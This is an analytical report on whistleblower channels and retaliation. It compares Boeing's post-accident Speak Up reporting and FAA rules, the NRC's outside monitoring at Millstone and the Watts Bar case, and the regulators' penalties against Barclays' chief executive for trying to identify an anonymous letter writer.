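These figures suggest that most of the growth came soon after the accident. A 220% rise means 3.2 times as many reports, so if it compares 2024 with 2023, reports grew by only about another quarter in 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body, says the 220% increase came after Boeing improved the channel's anonymity and its independence from line management. Those improvements may have kept the numbers high, but they are less likely to have caused the first jump, in January and February 2024, because the panel did not publish its recommendations until February 26. The accident, heavy news coverage and executives urging everyone to speak up would be enough to explain that jump.

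The rise does show that many more employees, or the same employees many more times, found Speak Up and thought it worth using. That is real progress for a channel that staff had told the panel they preferred to avoid. But growing trust is not the only possible explanation:

- The accident may have made old problems look serious enough to report.
- Training may have changed what people think is worth reporting. Boeing gave required safety training to nearly 160,000 employees.
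- Concerns that once went to a manager may now go to the website. The panel asked Boeing to start recording those, and if it enters them in Speak Up, the count will rise without anyone having become less afraid.

All of Boeing's figures are also ratios, and nobody can compare Boeing with other companies without the counts behind them. Readers would learn more from the share of senders who withheld their names, the number of reports Boeing substantiated and the time the repairs took. Tracking the senders' pay and job assignments for a year or two would reveal more about retaliation than any count of reports.

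### Boeing's changes and its own survey

Besides changing the website, Boeing stopped work at its main commercial airplane facilities for "quality stand-downs". More than 70,000 employees took part and gave over 27,000 suggestions, comments and complaints. Through these and smaller sessions, executives learned more about the weak training and the trouble with removal records. The NTSB thought many people would find it easier to speak in a group, but warned that the most forceful could dominate. Boeing also made Speak Up easier to use. In 2025, according to its *Global Sustainability Report* (2026), it carried out 475 unannounced product audits at its commercial sites. Such audits can find defects that nobody has reported.

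The panel had complained that Boeing had no data on whether its protections for ODA staff worked. Boeing now has some from a 2025 survey of more than 900 employees about interference, which had a 62% response rate. Boeing reports a "statistically significant improvement" since 2022 and very high awareness of the reporting channels.

The survey is better evidence than the number of reports because it includes people who never sent one. A "statistically significant" improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. The people most afraid of retaliation may also be the least willing to answer their employer's questions about it. An outside body could reduce that problem by running the survey and publishing the questions and the results for each site.

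Two former Boeing managers told the financial news service Zonebourse that the underlying problems persist (*Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX*). Boeing replied that some of the allegations made over the years were unfounded, and that it had dealt with or was still making progress on the rest.

### Allegations of retaliation and pressure

Boeing says on its website that its employees "are not retaliated against for speaking up", and cites as support its policy, which strictly prohibits retaliation. But the policy can't prove that none of Boeing's roughly 182,000 employees has broken it.

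One dispute shows why outsiders struggle to judge such claims. Fortune (2024) reported on two employees who had argued with supervisors for six months over safety practices. They said they had been afraid to use Speak Up because they thought the company would ignore them. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated. Ray Goforth, executive director of the union SPEEA, accused Boeing of hiding its report on the matter from the FAA and withholding it from the union, which he said had a right to see it under federal law. These are competing accounts, not a ruling, and the most useful evidence was in the report, which only Boeing had.

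In another case, the FAA did reach a finding. According to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the airplane did not meet the standards. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million civil penalty for this and hundreds of quality violations at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, and Boeing paid it in January 2026. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, while the panel was at work.

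The finding concerned pressure rather than retaliation, but it confirms that the danger the panel described was real. The penalty was the highest the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of the door plug accident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

### The FAA's rule on employee reporting

Boeing set up Speak Up before any FAA rule required a manufacturer to have such a channel. The first rule to do so was the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), issued that April. A safety management system is a company-wide process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. The FAA had required airlines to have one since 2015, and the new rule extended Part 5 of its regulations to others, including companies that both design and build aircraft. Boeing has until May 2027 to comply.

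The section on reporting, *14 C.F.R. § 5.71*, requires a "confidential employee reporting system" in which employees can report hazards and propose improvements "without concern of reprisal", a phrase the FAA added in the 2024 revision. The rule does not mention anonymity, so a company could apparently record every sender's name and still comply, as long as it keeps the names secret.

Every six months, companies that hold certificates for both the design and the production of an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of the reports they receive. If inspectors had read such summaries in 2023, they might have noticed repeated complaints about removal records. But the company writes the summary, which can't include what employees were too afraid to report. To find out whether employees can report "without concern of reprisal", the FAA would have to ask them, as the nuclear regulator does when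 it interviews plant workers.

The FAA's record with Boeing's earlier, voluntary safety management system is not encouraging. The agency accepted the system in 2020 because Boeing had set up the necessary processes and procedures. After the door plug accident, none of the 15 people the NTSB asked in the factory could explain what a safety management system was. None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee one, and none had audited Boeing's.

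The FAA has since increased its inspections, and its senior leaders began meeting with Boeing weekly after the accident. In its September 2024 statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA said it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking the completion of each. Employees can still be afraid after a recommendation is completed. In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene a new independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's whole commercial airplane business.

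The FAA has meanwhile returned some of Boeing's authority. Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates that confirm each new 737 MAX or 787 is safe to fly. Over eight months, inspectors found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates again. This was a sensible test of the finished airplanes, but it did not measure whether employees felt safe reporting problems. The FAA said it would keep assessing Boeing's safety culture. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

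## Outside monitors at the Millstone nuclear station

At the Millstone nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, the regulator made the owner pay outsiders to question the staff, whereas Boeing ran its own survey about pressure on its employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, issued the order in October 1996, when all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down. The outsiders had to oversee the plant's employee concerns program, an office where staff could raise concerns without going through their managers, and judge whether people could raise concerns without retaliation. The order stayed in force until March 1999.

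### How Millstone treated people who raised concerns

Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, shut the reactors down between November 1995 and March 1996, one for planned refueling and the other two because of faults in safety equipment. Other problems soon emerged. At the oldest reactor, workers had often moved used fuel into a storage pool sooner than the license allowed, and had put more hot fuel there than the pool's cooling system could safely handle. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames the backlog of problems on workers' fear that managers would retaliate if they reported what they saw.

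An NRC review group reported in September 1996 after reviewing ten years of files. The NRC calls a concern brought to it from outside an "allegation," and it had received an average of 42 a year about Millstone. The group took this as a sign that the plant's own program was not resolving concerns. Employees said that managers who had discriminated against people for speaking up had not faced appropriate discipline.

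The company already knew most of this. An internal task group had reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers in August 1991, and a contractor found in 1995 that the old culture remained. In January 1996 another internal study found that managers tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns, and that executives had never properly supported the concerns program.

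So the company had described its own problem fairly accurately for five years without fixing it. The NRC had confirmed many of the complaints and penalized the company, but that had not fixed the problem either. The best argument for what the NRC did next is that another internal study would probably have reached the same conclusions and been just as ineffective.

### What the order required

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) barred the company from restarting any reactor until it had a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and an outside monitor to oversee the plan. The NRC reasoned that some employees must have seen the many defects then turning up at Millstone and kept quiet about them.

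The company had 30 days to propose a monitor, and the NRC had to approve both the monitor and its work plan. Nobody on the monitoring team could have been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. The team would have "unfettered site access" once its members had passed the usual security checks. It had to report its findings at least every three months to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation.

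The order also covered workers who brought a concern to the monitor instead of the company. The monitor was to encourage them to go to the company or, if they wouldn't, to the NRC. If they refused both, the monitor had to take the concern and forward it to the NRC. The monitor had to limit who learned the worker's name but could not withhold it from the NRC. A worker who wanted to be anonymous to the NRC would have had to keep their name from the monitor too.

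The monitoring had no fixed end date. It would continue until the company had shown through its performance, to the NRC's satisfaction, that it had corrected the conditions that had led to the order.

### Little Harbor's independence and access

Northeast Utilities proposed Little Harbor Consultants as its outside monitor in December 1996. The NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval in August. Because the company chose and paid its own monitor, it could easily have ended up with a friendly one.

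*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes the NRC's precautions. NRC staff read the team members' resumes, interviewed each of them at length by telephone, and asked both firms to certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent of the company. The team included people who had run or evaluated concerns programs at other plants, and a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal. Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that it could not hope to win later work by writing favorable reports.

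Little Harbor's president, John Beck, told the NRC's commissioners in January 1999 that nobody had ever refused to give his team information, kept it out of a meeting or stopped it from talking to anyone. The team sat in on the concerns program's meetings, watched its staff take in new cases, read case files and interviewed people who had used the program. It also investigated allegations of retaliation itself.

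Between May 1997 and April 1998, Little Harbor, the company and the NRC held nine public meetings near the plant. By the end of March 1998, Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations, and the company had answered all but the latest four. Little Harbor had fully accepted 43 of the answers, had accepted another 24 but wanted to keep watching, and was still evaluating 40.

The NRC also checked the monitor's work and found gaps. Little Harbor did not formally track the company's answers until early 1998. Its first quarterly report consisted largely of references to slides, and the NRC considered it too thin, but the next one was much fuller.

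### Deciding what was good enough

The company proposed four tests for restarting a reactor:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve them effectively.
- The concerns program deals effectively with those that managers have not resolved.
- Managers find and fix the parts of the plant where people are afraid or unable to speak.

Little Harbor had its own list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, which it sorted under the company's four tests. It graded each attribute on a scale from red (significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). An attribute graded red or the lowest yellow was not good enough for a restart. Little Harbor based the grades on interviews, program reviews and its own investigations, so they involved a good deal of judgment.

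The NRC had a more practical checklist for the concerns program. It asked whether employees knew about the program, whether the program kept concerns confidential and dealt with them promptly, and whether it put the most serious safety matters first. It also asked whether people heard what happened to their concerns, and whether anyone looked into complaints about the program itself. The NRC also assessed the wider "safety conscious work environment", its term for a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns. It looked at managers' training, employees' understanding of the policy, and plans for the problem areas.

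By April 1998 the concerns program had about 25 staff, up from three or four before the order. They tried to keep the identity of anyone who raised a concern confidential, even if that person had not asked them to. A panel of employees oversaw the program and surveyed about 300 people every quarter.

Little Harbor relied mainly on structured interviews, asking each interviewee the same questions. It interviewed 239 people in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It chose them from every work group and department, so the interviews included people who had never reported anything.

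The wording of such questions matters. According to Thompson (1997), in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations*, the 1996 review group had warned that employees do not give meaningful answers to direct questions about these matters. Asking about co-workers may avoid this problem, because a frightened employee can answer without admitting to being afraid. Little Harbor found in 1997, according to Lochbaum, that 11% of respondents knew of co-workers who would not take a concern to the program. This does not mean that 11% of the workforce would have avoided the program, since several people may have had the same colleague in mind.

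NRC staff also read 18 files that the concerns program had closed or resolved since July 1997. They found that the program had protected people's identities and investigated fairly, though it had closed one case too early and was sometimes slow to reply. They confirmed that the company had carried out the correction in only two of the 18 cases. Little Harbor checked 100 reports from the plant's ordinary system for recording faults and found only three with a questionable classification.

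### Setbacks during the oversight

The old behavior did not stop immediately when the monitors arrived. In July 1997 the company disciplined current and former members of its training department, and some of them alleged retaliation. That summer it also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated both cases. A third dispute began the following winter, while an NRC team was at the plant. The company moved a maintenance manager to another department, and the manager's staff questioned why.

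Little Harbor reported in July 1997 that the concerns program was not following its own manual, was not resolving concerns consistently and had lost the confidence of some employees. Little Harbor saw improvement by November and judged in December that the program was working effectively.

The company responded to the summer's disputes by setting up an Executive Review Board. The board's senior managers checked proposed discipline, dismissals and some contractor layoffs for possible retaliation before they took effect. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999), the board handled more than 734 cases in 1998. In January 1999, it found that a manager choosing which contractors would leave a project had ignored the agreed procedure, and it sent the decision back.

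A board of the company's own managers can act before anyone loses a job, although it is not independent. The regulator, the NRC, was far slower and in January 1999 had still not finished its enforcement action over the valve contractors' case, which was then about 18 months old.

### The figures at restart and at closure

The NRC authorized the restart of Unit 3, the newest reactor, in June 1998. Seven months later, its staff recommended closing the order that required third-party oversight, and the company presented its latest figures to the commissioners the same month. Travers (1999) sets out the staff's case in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*.

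| Measure | Before the restart | Before closure |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | 74 in 1997; 5 a month in January and February 1998 | Less than 1 a month in the second half of 1998 |
| Past users who would use the program again | 88% | About 83% |
| Average age of concerns under investigation | More than 50 days in the first half of 1998 | Fewer than 32 days in the second half |
| Problem areas still open | 9 in March 1998, down from 33 in mid-1997 | 7 of the 54 found so far, with 9 more under review |

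The figures for 1996 and 1997 are more informative than the later, more striking fall in allegations to the NRC, because they can be compared with the company's own. The NRC received 71 allegations in 1996 and 74 in 1997, the most for any American nuclear plant that year. Meanwhile, concerns brought to the company's program rose from 96 to 199. The company substantiated about 55% of them in both years, so the extra concerns do not seem to have been weaker than the old ones. Employees were apparently taking more real problems to the program, although the company decided what counted as substantiated.

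The drop from 88% to 83% may not reflect a real decline, because the first figure came from Little Harbor and the second from the company, which said its own measure had hardly changed. Both figures exclude people who were too wary to use the program.

The number of problem areas is harder to trust. The NRC noticed that the company had stopped listing areas where it had caught the trouble early and was already working on it. That may have been sensible management, but NRC staff warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

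The company's broader surveys were encouraging. In December 1998, 96% of respondents agreed that their immediate supervisor was interested in hearing their safety concerns, and about 85% thought the plant had a healthy environment for raising them. In another survey, 89% said they would take a concern to their managers.

Late in 1998, however, more of the people who used the program asked it to keep their names confidential. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked why they would do this if they trusted their managers. The company answered that it was reorganizing and that people who had lost out on a job wanted privacy. One of its vice presidents added that people were moving from anonymous reports to confidential ones, and that this showed confidence in the program. That is a fair point, but someone who trusts the program with their name may still be afraid of their boss. The company's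 chart gave a single figure for "anonymous or confidential" concerns, which hides the difference between the two.

Retaliation was the hardest thing to measure. The company tracked the number of cases, and Little Harbor reported that the complaints were becoming less serious. But the most useful evidence came from the 1997 disputes, in which outsiders could see what the company had done and whether it would reverse its actions.

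### The argument over ending the oversight

Beck told the commissioners that outside oversight should end when it no longer made a difference, and that Millstone had reached that point. His colleague Billie Garde was more cautious. She said employees did not yet fully trust the company, and that the company should keep the new safeguards at least through the reorganization and the next refueling.

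The NRC's staff told Jackson that they had independently questioned some employees, but not enough to draw statistical conclusions. They had left the rigorous interviews to Little Harbor. The NRC did have a contractor who visited the plant about every three weeks, but it did not publish his reports. Jackson also asked what would prompt the NRC to step in again. The staff mentioned a rise in allegations, among other things, but had no ready list, so she told them to send her one.

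Workers might also have distrusted the NRC, whose inspector general had just criticized its handling of harassment complaints at Millstone. John Markowicz, vice chairman of a state advisory council on nuclear energy, said that employees who were reluctant to use the company's program might now be reluctant to go to the NRC as well. He guessed that perhaps 5% or 6% of employees were still reluctant. About 2,600 employees and contractors had answered one of the company's surveys, so this could have been more than 100 people. He wanted Little Harbor to stay on call until the company had finished its reorganization and restarted Unit 2, and until the NRC had dealt with the inspector general's findings.

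The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four of the five commissioners voted to lift the order. Jackson dissented in part. The staff had admitted there was still "some fragility" in the programs and were counting on further outside audits. She wanted those audits to be legally binding.

Instead, the company promised to keep Little Harbor on voluntarily for periodic assessments, with reports going to the public, the NRC and management at the same time. Little Harbor would also run a toll-free number. This required waiving the 12-month ban on further work, and the NRC's staff did not object. Residents trusted Little Harbor, so there was a good case for keeping it. But the waiver let the firm that had supported lifting the order earn money from the company afterwards, which the ban was meant to prevent. Nothing suggests that Little Harbor softened its findings, and NRC staff praised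 how critical it had been. Still, a regulator that expects to want the same monitor later would do better to settle the terms at the start.

The results seem to have lasted. Lochbaum, a frequent critic of the NRC, wrote in 2017 that Millstone had reported safety problems since then, but he attributed them to causes such as poor maintenance and faulty equipment rather than a poor safety culture. Nobody can say how much Little Harbor contributed, because the company had also replaced many of its leaders and had lost more than two years of income from every reactor, which gave it a strong incentive to change.

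### How the NRC watches other plants

Few plants get this much attention. Elsewhere the NRC relies on its inspectors, on reports from workers and on a rule called 10 CFR 50.7, which forbids employers to discriminate against workers for raising safety concerns with the employer or the NRC. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, while the Department of Labor handles remedies for the worker.

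The NRC often enforces the rule too slowly to reassure employees. In December 1996 it fined the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey $80,000 for discrimination in 1993 and 1994. Garde told the commissioners that if the NRC does not investigate retaliation promptly, employees will turn to Congress and the press.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at each plant, where workers can talk to them. Other inspectors visit periodically to check how the plant finds and fixes problems, and ask staff whether they feel free to raise concerns. But the NRC does not directly assess a plant's safety culture. Lochbaum explains that this is the owner's job. If allegations or interviews suggest that people are afraid to raise concerns, the NRC may send the owner a letter, ask for a plan and follow up with meetings and inspections. It can also issue an order.

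Interviews sometimes reveal that workers fear retaliation. At San Onofre in California in 2010, nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed believed that managers would retaliate against anyone who took a safety concern to the agency. The NRC wrote to the owner, which drew up a 33-step plan.

Even when employees feel free to speak, managers can fail to fix the problems they report. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the steel on top of the reactor, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Employees had reported problems, but managers had failed to fix them. Davis-Besse could have scored well on a survey that asked only whether people felt free to speak. The NRC had thought so well of the plant that it had moved inspectors' time elsewhere. After the reactor restarted in 2004, the NRC required outside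 assessments of the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years.

The NRC has had a similar problem among its own staff. Lochbaum cites a 2015 survey in which 13% of them said they could not report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal.

### Whether complaints to the NRC show distrust

Workers who trust the plant's own channel have little reason to go to the government. Many allegations to the NRC might therefore mean that workers distrust the plant, as the review group had concluded about Millstone. In January 1997 Thompson, then the NRC's acting executive director, reported on how well this explanation fit the four plants with the most allegations after Millstone. The average for all nuclear plant sites in fiscal year 1996 was 10 allegations.

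| Plant | Allegations, fiscal 1992 | Allegations, fiscal 1996 | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar, Tennessee | 64 | 32 | Construction was ending and contractors were leaving |
| Salem, New Jersey | 4 | 37 | The owner was cutting staff and replacing managers |
| San Onofre, California | 4 | 27 | The owner was cutting staff and had been in hard talks with the union |
| St. Lucie, Florida | 8 | 44 | The owner had cut about 13% of staff in a year, and equipment problems were growing |

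The last column shows why allegation counts are hard to interpret. Layoffs may make people angry or afraid, a plant with more faults gives them more to report, and a large workforce will produce more allegations than a small one. Thompson concluded that the raw numbers were weak evidence about any one plant and a poor basis for comparing plants.

At St. Lucie, for example, NRC inspectors found in May 1996 that employees were not afraid to raise safety concerns, even with the NRC, and had a good deal of confidence in their managers. But some employees doubted that the concerns program would protect their identities, and the inspectors agreed that its methods of investigation could reveal who had raised a concern. The program was also sometimes late in resolving technical concerns. Later, an employee took a concern about emergency planning to the NRC because the plant had not dealt with it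 in time. The high count may have been due more to slow answers than to fear.

Thompson's remedy was to compare the number of allegations made to the NRC with the number of concerns raised through the plant's own program. If the NRC receives many and the plant few, workers probably distrust the plant, and if the reverse is true, the plant's program is probably working. At Millstone this comparison would have shown the improvement in 1997, when allegations to the NRC barely changed but concerns brought to the company doubled.

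The comparison is much less useful when both numbers fall. At Watts Bar, allegations to the NRC had halved since 1992, and in fiscal 1996 the plant's own program also received half as many concerns as the year before. Both numbers would fall if contractors left and the plant fixed its problems, or if people stopped reporting concerns to anyone.

Thompson also proposed checking whether complaints came from one department or from all over the plant, because a plant-wide total can hide serious problems in a small group.

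### Watts Bar, twenty years later

In 1997 the NRC had good reasons not to intervene at Watts Bar. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that owned the plant, had a large concerns program, and its inspector general had surveyed the site. The NRC had fined TVA heavily in discrimination cases, and allegations of harassment had fallen from 27 a year to 7. Thompson proposed only to watch the trend. But he acknowledged that the NRC's inspections of the concerns program in 1993 and 1995 had concentrated on construction and testing, and did not represent the plant's current operations.

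In March 2016 the NRC sent TVA a "chilling effect letter" about the operators of the Watts Bar reactor. *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that the NRC had concluded the operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns through every available route without fear of retaliation. The NRC's press release (2016) added that people outside the control room may have had undue influence over some of the licensed operators inside it. According to Lochbaum, several operators had told the NRC that managers were basing decisions on schedules rather than safety.

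The trouble surfaced almost 20 years after the 1997 review, so missing it was not a failure of the review. But a plant-wide count of concerns could easily have missed it, because it was in a single department. TVA's managers had more information about the plant than the NRC did, including whatever had reached their own concerns program, and they had not fixed the problem.

The NRC began its review in late 2015. It drew on allegations, inspections and several months of interviews with staff, according to a copy of its letter on a blog, *tva watts bar nuclear plant chilled* (2016). The interviews mattered because a few complaints could have come from a few unhappy people. TVA's other internal channel, its inspector general's hotline, did work. It received a complaint about the operations department on January 4, 2016, and the inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC,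 according to the office's *Request for Final Action* (2017). The inspector general does not answer to the plant's managers, which may be why someone chose that hotline.

The NRC had found no serious safety violations at that point and acted on the fear alone. At Millstone, it had waited until all three reactors were out of service.

In its formal answer in April 2016, TVA told the NRC that it had changed several senior managers and some of its procedures (*Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment*, 2016). The NRC made a follow-up visit that September (NRC inspection report, 2016) and held more interviews with staff to see whether TVA's programs were working (NRC inspection report, 2017).

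TVA's inspector general was not satisfied and hired a consulting firm to examine TVA's own account of what had gone wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* notes that none of the 51 corrective actions TVA had listed concerned upper management. The inspector general suggested that this omission might help explain why chilled work environments had kept recurring at TVA for a decade. Millstone's owner had made a similar mistake in the early 1990s, when it kept studying the problem without holding its managers to account.

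Lochbaum's February 2017 conclusion that the NRC's interventions had been successful and lasting was therefore premature for Watts Bar. After mediation that June, TVA agreed to many further corrections, which the NRC made binding in a Confirmatory Order. In October 2018, more than two and a half years after the letter, TVA was still reporting to the NRC on its progress, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

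The NRC's current guidance still depends heavily on workers coming forward. But if a department's staff have given up on both the plant and the NRC, they won't make allegations, and inspectors will learn of the department's problems only by asking.

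## The Barclays chief executive who tried to identify an anonymous letter writer

In the summer of 2016 Jes Staley, chief executive of the British bank Barclays, twice told the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about an executive he had brought to the bank, but they never did. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks and insurers. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which supervises the bank's New York branch, also investigated.

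### The two letters

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), a Barclays board member received the first letter on June 21, 2016. The writer used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer raised personal concerns about the new executive, how Barclays had hired him, and what Staley had known and done about the matter at a previous employer. The letter reached the compliance department the same day, and its whistleblowing team opened a case.

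A second letter with similar complaints, from writers who described themselves as Barclays employees, reached the bank's New York office on June 24. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, an account of the New York order, reports that they signed it "Concerned FIGers," after the Financial Institutions Group, the division the executive had joined. The signature made the complaint more credible, but it also narrowed the possible writers from the whole bank to one division.

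Staley had a copy of the first letter by June 23. Hamblin writes that under the bank's policy, Staley should have passed the letters to the whistleblowing team and shown them to nobody else. Instead, he emailed the first letter that day to a friend outside the bank who had worked with him and the executive, and he discussed it with another former colleague three days later. He wanted the executive to have some support if the letter became public.

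### The first attempt

Staley did not think the first letter counted as whistleblowing. Barclays' policy covered only employees, and this writer claimed to be a shareholder. The letter was about a hire and events at another company, and he thought it was false and malicious. He suspected that someone from the previous employer had written it. But he also believed some of the old allegations about the executive.

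On June 28 he asked the security department to get hold of the letter and identify its author. He did not try to identify the author of the second letter because it appeared to come from employees, although he thought the same people had probably written both. The FCA pointed out that finding the author of one letter could then have exposed the author of the other.

Security staff asked colleagues in the United States what they could learn from a letter and its envelope. The next day Staley met the heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources. He was told that tracing an anonymous letter was generally a bad idea, that compliance might consider the letters whistleblowing, and that he should not try to find out who wrote them. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team told security that tracing the author was not acceptable, and security told its American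 colleagues to stop.

### The second attempt

On July 8, compliance told Staley by telephone that the investigation was not finished but that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Compliance also said it would not try to identify the author in this case. Staley later could not remember the details of the call. He took it to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and that he could decide what to do about it, but he did not check this with compliance. On July 7, the whistleblowing team had told his office that it was still treating both letters as whistleblowing. Neither he nor his office could recall whether anyone passed that on to him.

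On July 11 Staley told security that he had clearance to look for the author. His office supplied the envelope, and a Barclays employee in the United States took it to outside contacts. By July 27 the bank knew when and where someone had bought the postage, and what it cost. Security then tried to get video footage of the purchase, which could have narrowed the possible authors to one person. It could not get the footage, and on August 3 it told Staley that it could not identify the author. He asked whether there was any way to reply to the writer, and there was not.

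Hamblin's account differs from the British one. The outside help came from the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. Someone at the bank told an inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity," although there was no evidence of a crime. The head of the whistleblowing team also told Staley directly that the letters were a whistleblowing matter and that he must not try to find out who wrote them. The team head thought Staley had agreed, but three days later Staley resumed trying to identify the writers.

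The British regulators accepted that Staley had misunderstood, which is harder to believe if the New York account is right. A written record would have helped settle this, but according to Hamblin, compliance kept no record of its warnings. The FCA found that compliance's note of the July 8 call recorded only that it had updated Staley and that there were no issues to follow up.

### How the board and the regulators found out

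The whistleblowing team had largely finished its investigation by mid-September 2016 and found the allegations unsubstantiated. The FCA took no position on whether they were true. The board learned in early 2017 of the attempt to identify the author, about half a year after the attempt ended, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018). Neither British notice explains how the board found out. The board commissioned an investigation, and in early March, after seeing the preliminary findings, Barclays notified the FCA and the PRA. They opened their own investigations on April 7.

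### The penalties and what the regulators did not find

| Regulator | Who paid | Penalty | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Staley | £321,200 | Failure to act with "due skill, care and diligence" (Individual Conduct Rule 2) |
| PRA | Staley | £321,230 | The same rule in the PRA's rulebook |
| NYDFS | Barclays and its New York branch | $15 million | New York banking law: weak governance and controls over whistleblowing, and failure to report misconduct immediately |

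The law firm Orrick (2018) sets out the New York regulator's grounds and adds that the regulator credited Barclays for cooperating, including by hiring a consultant to review its whistleblowing arrangements. Barclays (2018) described the result as a settlement. Each British regulator set its fine at 10% of Staley's annual income of about £4.6 million, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus.

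The British regulators did not fine the bank, as the Law Gazette noted. They also did not find that Staley had broken the rules on purpose, and the FCA classed his breach as negligent. Barclays stressed in a statement, quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA to fine Barclays boss Staley over whistleblowing conduct*, that the regulators did not accuse him of lacking integrity or fitness for the job. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) banning him from senior posts concerns a separate matter. The regulators made no finding of retaliation, and punishing the writers would have been hard because nobody identified them.

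The PRA put the breach at the lower end of the scale, partly because Staley had accepted his colleagues' advice to stop. That is generous, given that he started again 12 days later. But the PRA recognized that if he had found the authors, the damage to the bank's whistleblowing culture would have been high, and other people might not have dared to report.

### Staley's explanation

Jones (2018), in *FCA fines Barclays CEO £642,430 over whistleblowing conduct*, reported that Staley publicly said he had been trying to protect a colleague. Staley saw the first letter as an attempt to "assassinate" the colleague's character. He also thought the letters might be part of a campaign that would make it harder for him to hire senior people from competitors, and wanted to stop it by finding out who was behind it.

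Staley may well have been sincere, but a rule that protects anonymous reporters has to protect them from sincere bosses too. People accused of something often believe that the accuser is lying or has a grudge. Staley was a subject of the complaint and a key witness, so he was badly placed to judge it. The FCA's main criticism was that he did not recognize this conflict of interest and keep his distance.

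His reasoning was also circular. He wanted to identify the writers to prove that the letters were not whistleblowing, but if they were whistleblowing, he should not have tried to identify the writers. A policy that protects only employees makes this mistake easy, because nobody can tell whether an anonymous writer is an employee. The whistleblowing team understood the problem and investigated reports the same way whether they seemed to come from inside or outside the bank.

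The one exception in Barclays' policy allowed the bank to try to identify the sender of a report and discipline them if the whistleblowing team found the report both false and malicious. In practice, compliance made that decision. The exception is defensible because a malicious lie can ruin someone's career, but it is safe only if the accused has no say in when it applies.

### The rules and the whistleblowers' champion

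British whistleblowing rules for banks were changing during this period. Before 2016 the FCA offered mainly guidance. From March 7, 2016, a bank had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, a senior person responsible for seeing that its whistleblowing arrangements are sound, independent and effective. The other new rules took effect on September 7, a month after Staley's last known exchange with security about the letter.

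The FCA's rules are in chapter 18 of the part of its handbook on senior management and systems, known as SYSC. The FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing* requires a bank to:

- handle reports effectively when the sender asks for confidentiality or gives no name;
- take reasonable measures to stop anyone under its control from victimizing a whistleblower;
- give the whistleblower feedback where this is feasible and appropriate;
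- keep records of reports, how it treated them and what came of them;
- train its staff, with additional training for managers and the people who run the channel;
- report to its board at least once a year on how well the arrangements work;
- tell the FCA promptly if it contests and loses an employment tribunal case over its treatment of a whistleblower.

The matching PRA rules require a "specific, independent and autonomous channel" for reports. In the summer of 2016, the PRA already had a similarly worded rule for employees' reports. The September rules also extended protection to concerns raised by "any person," so a bank could no longer argue that a shareholder's letter did not count.

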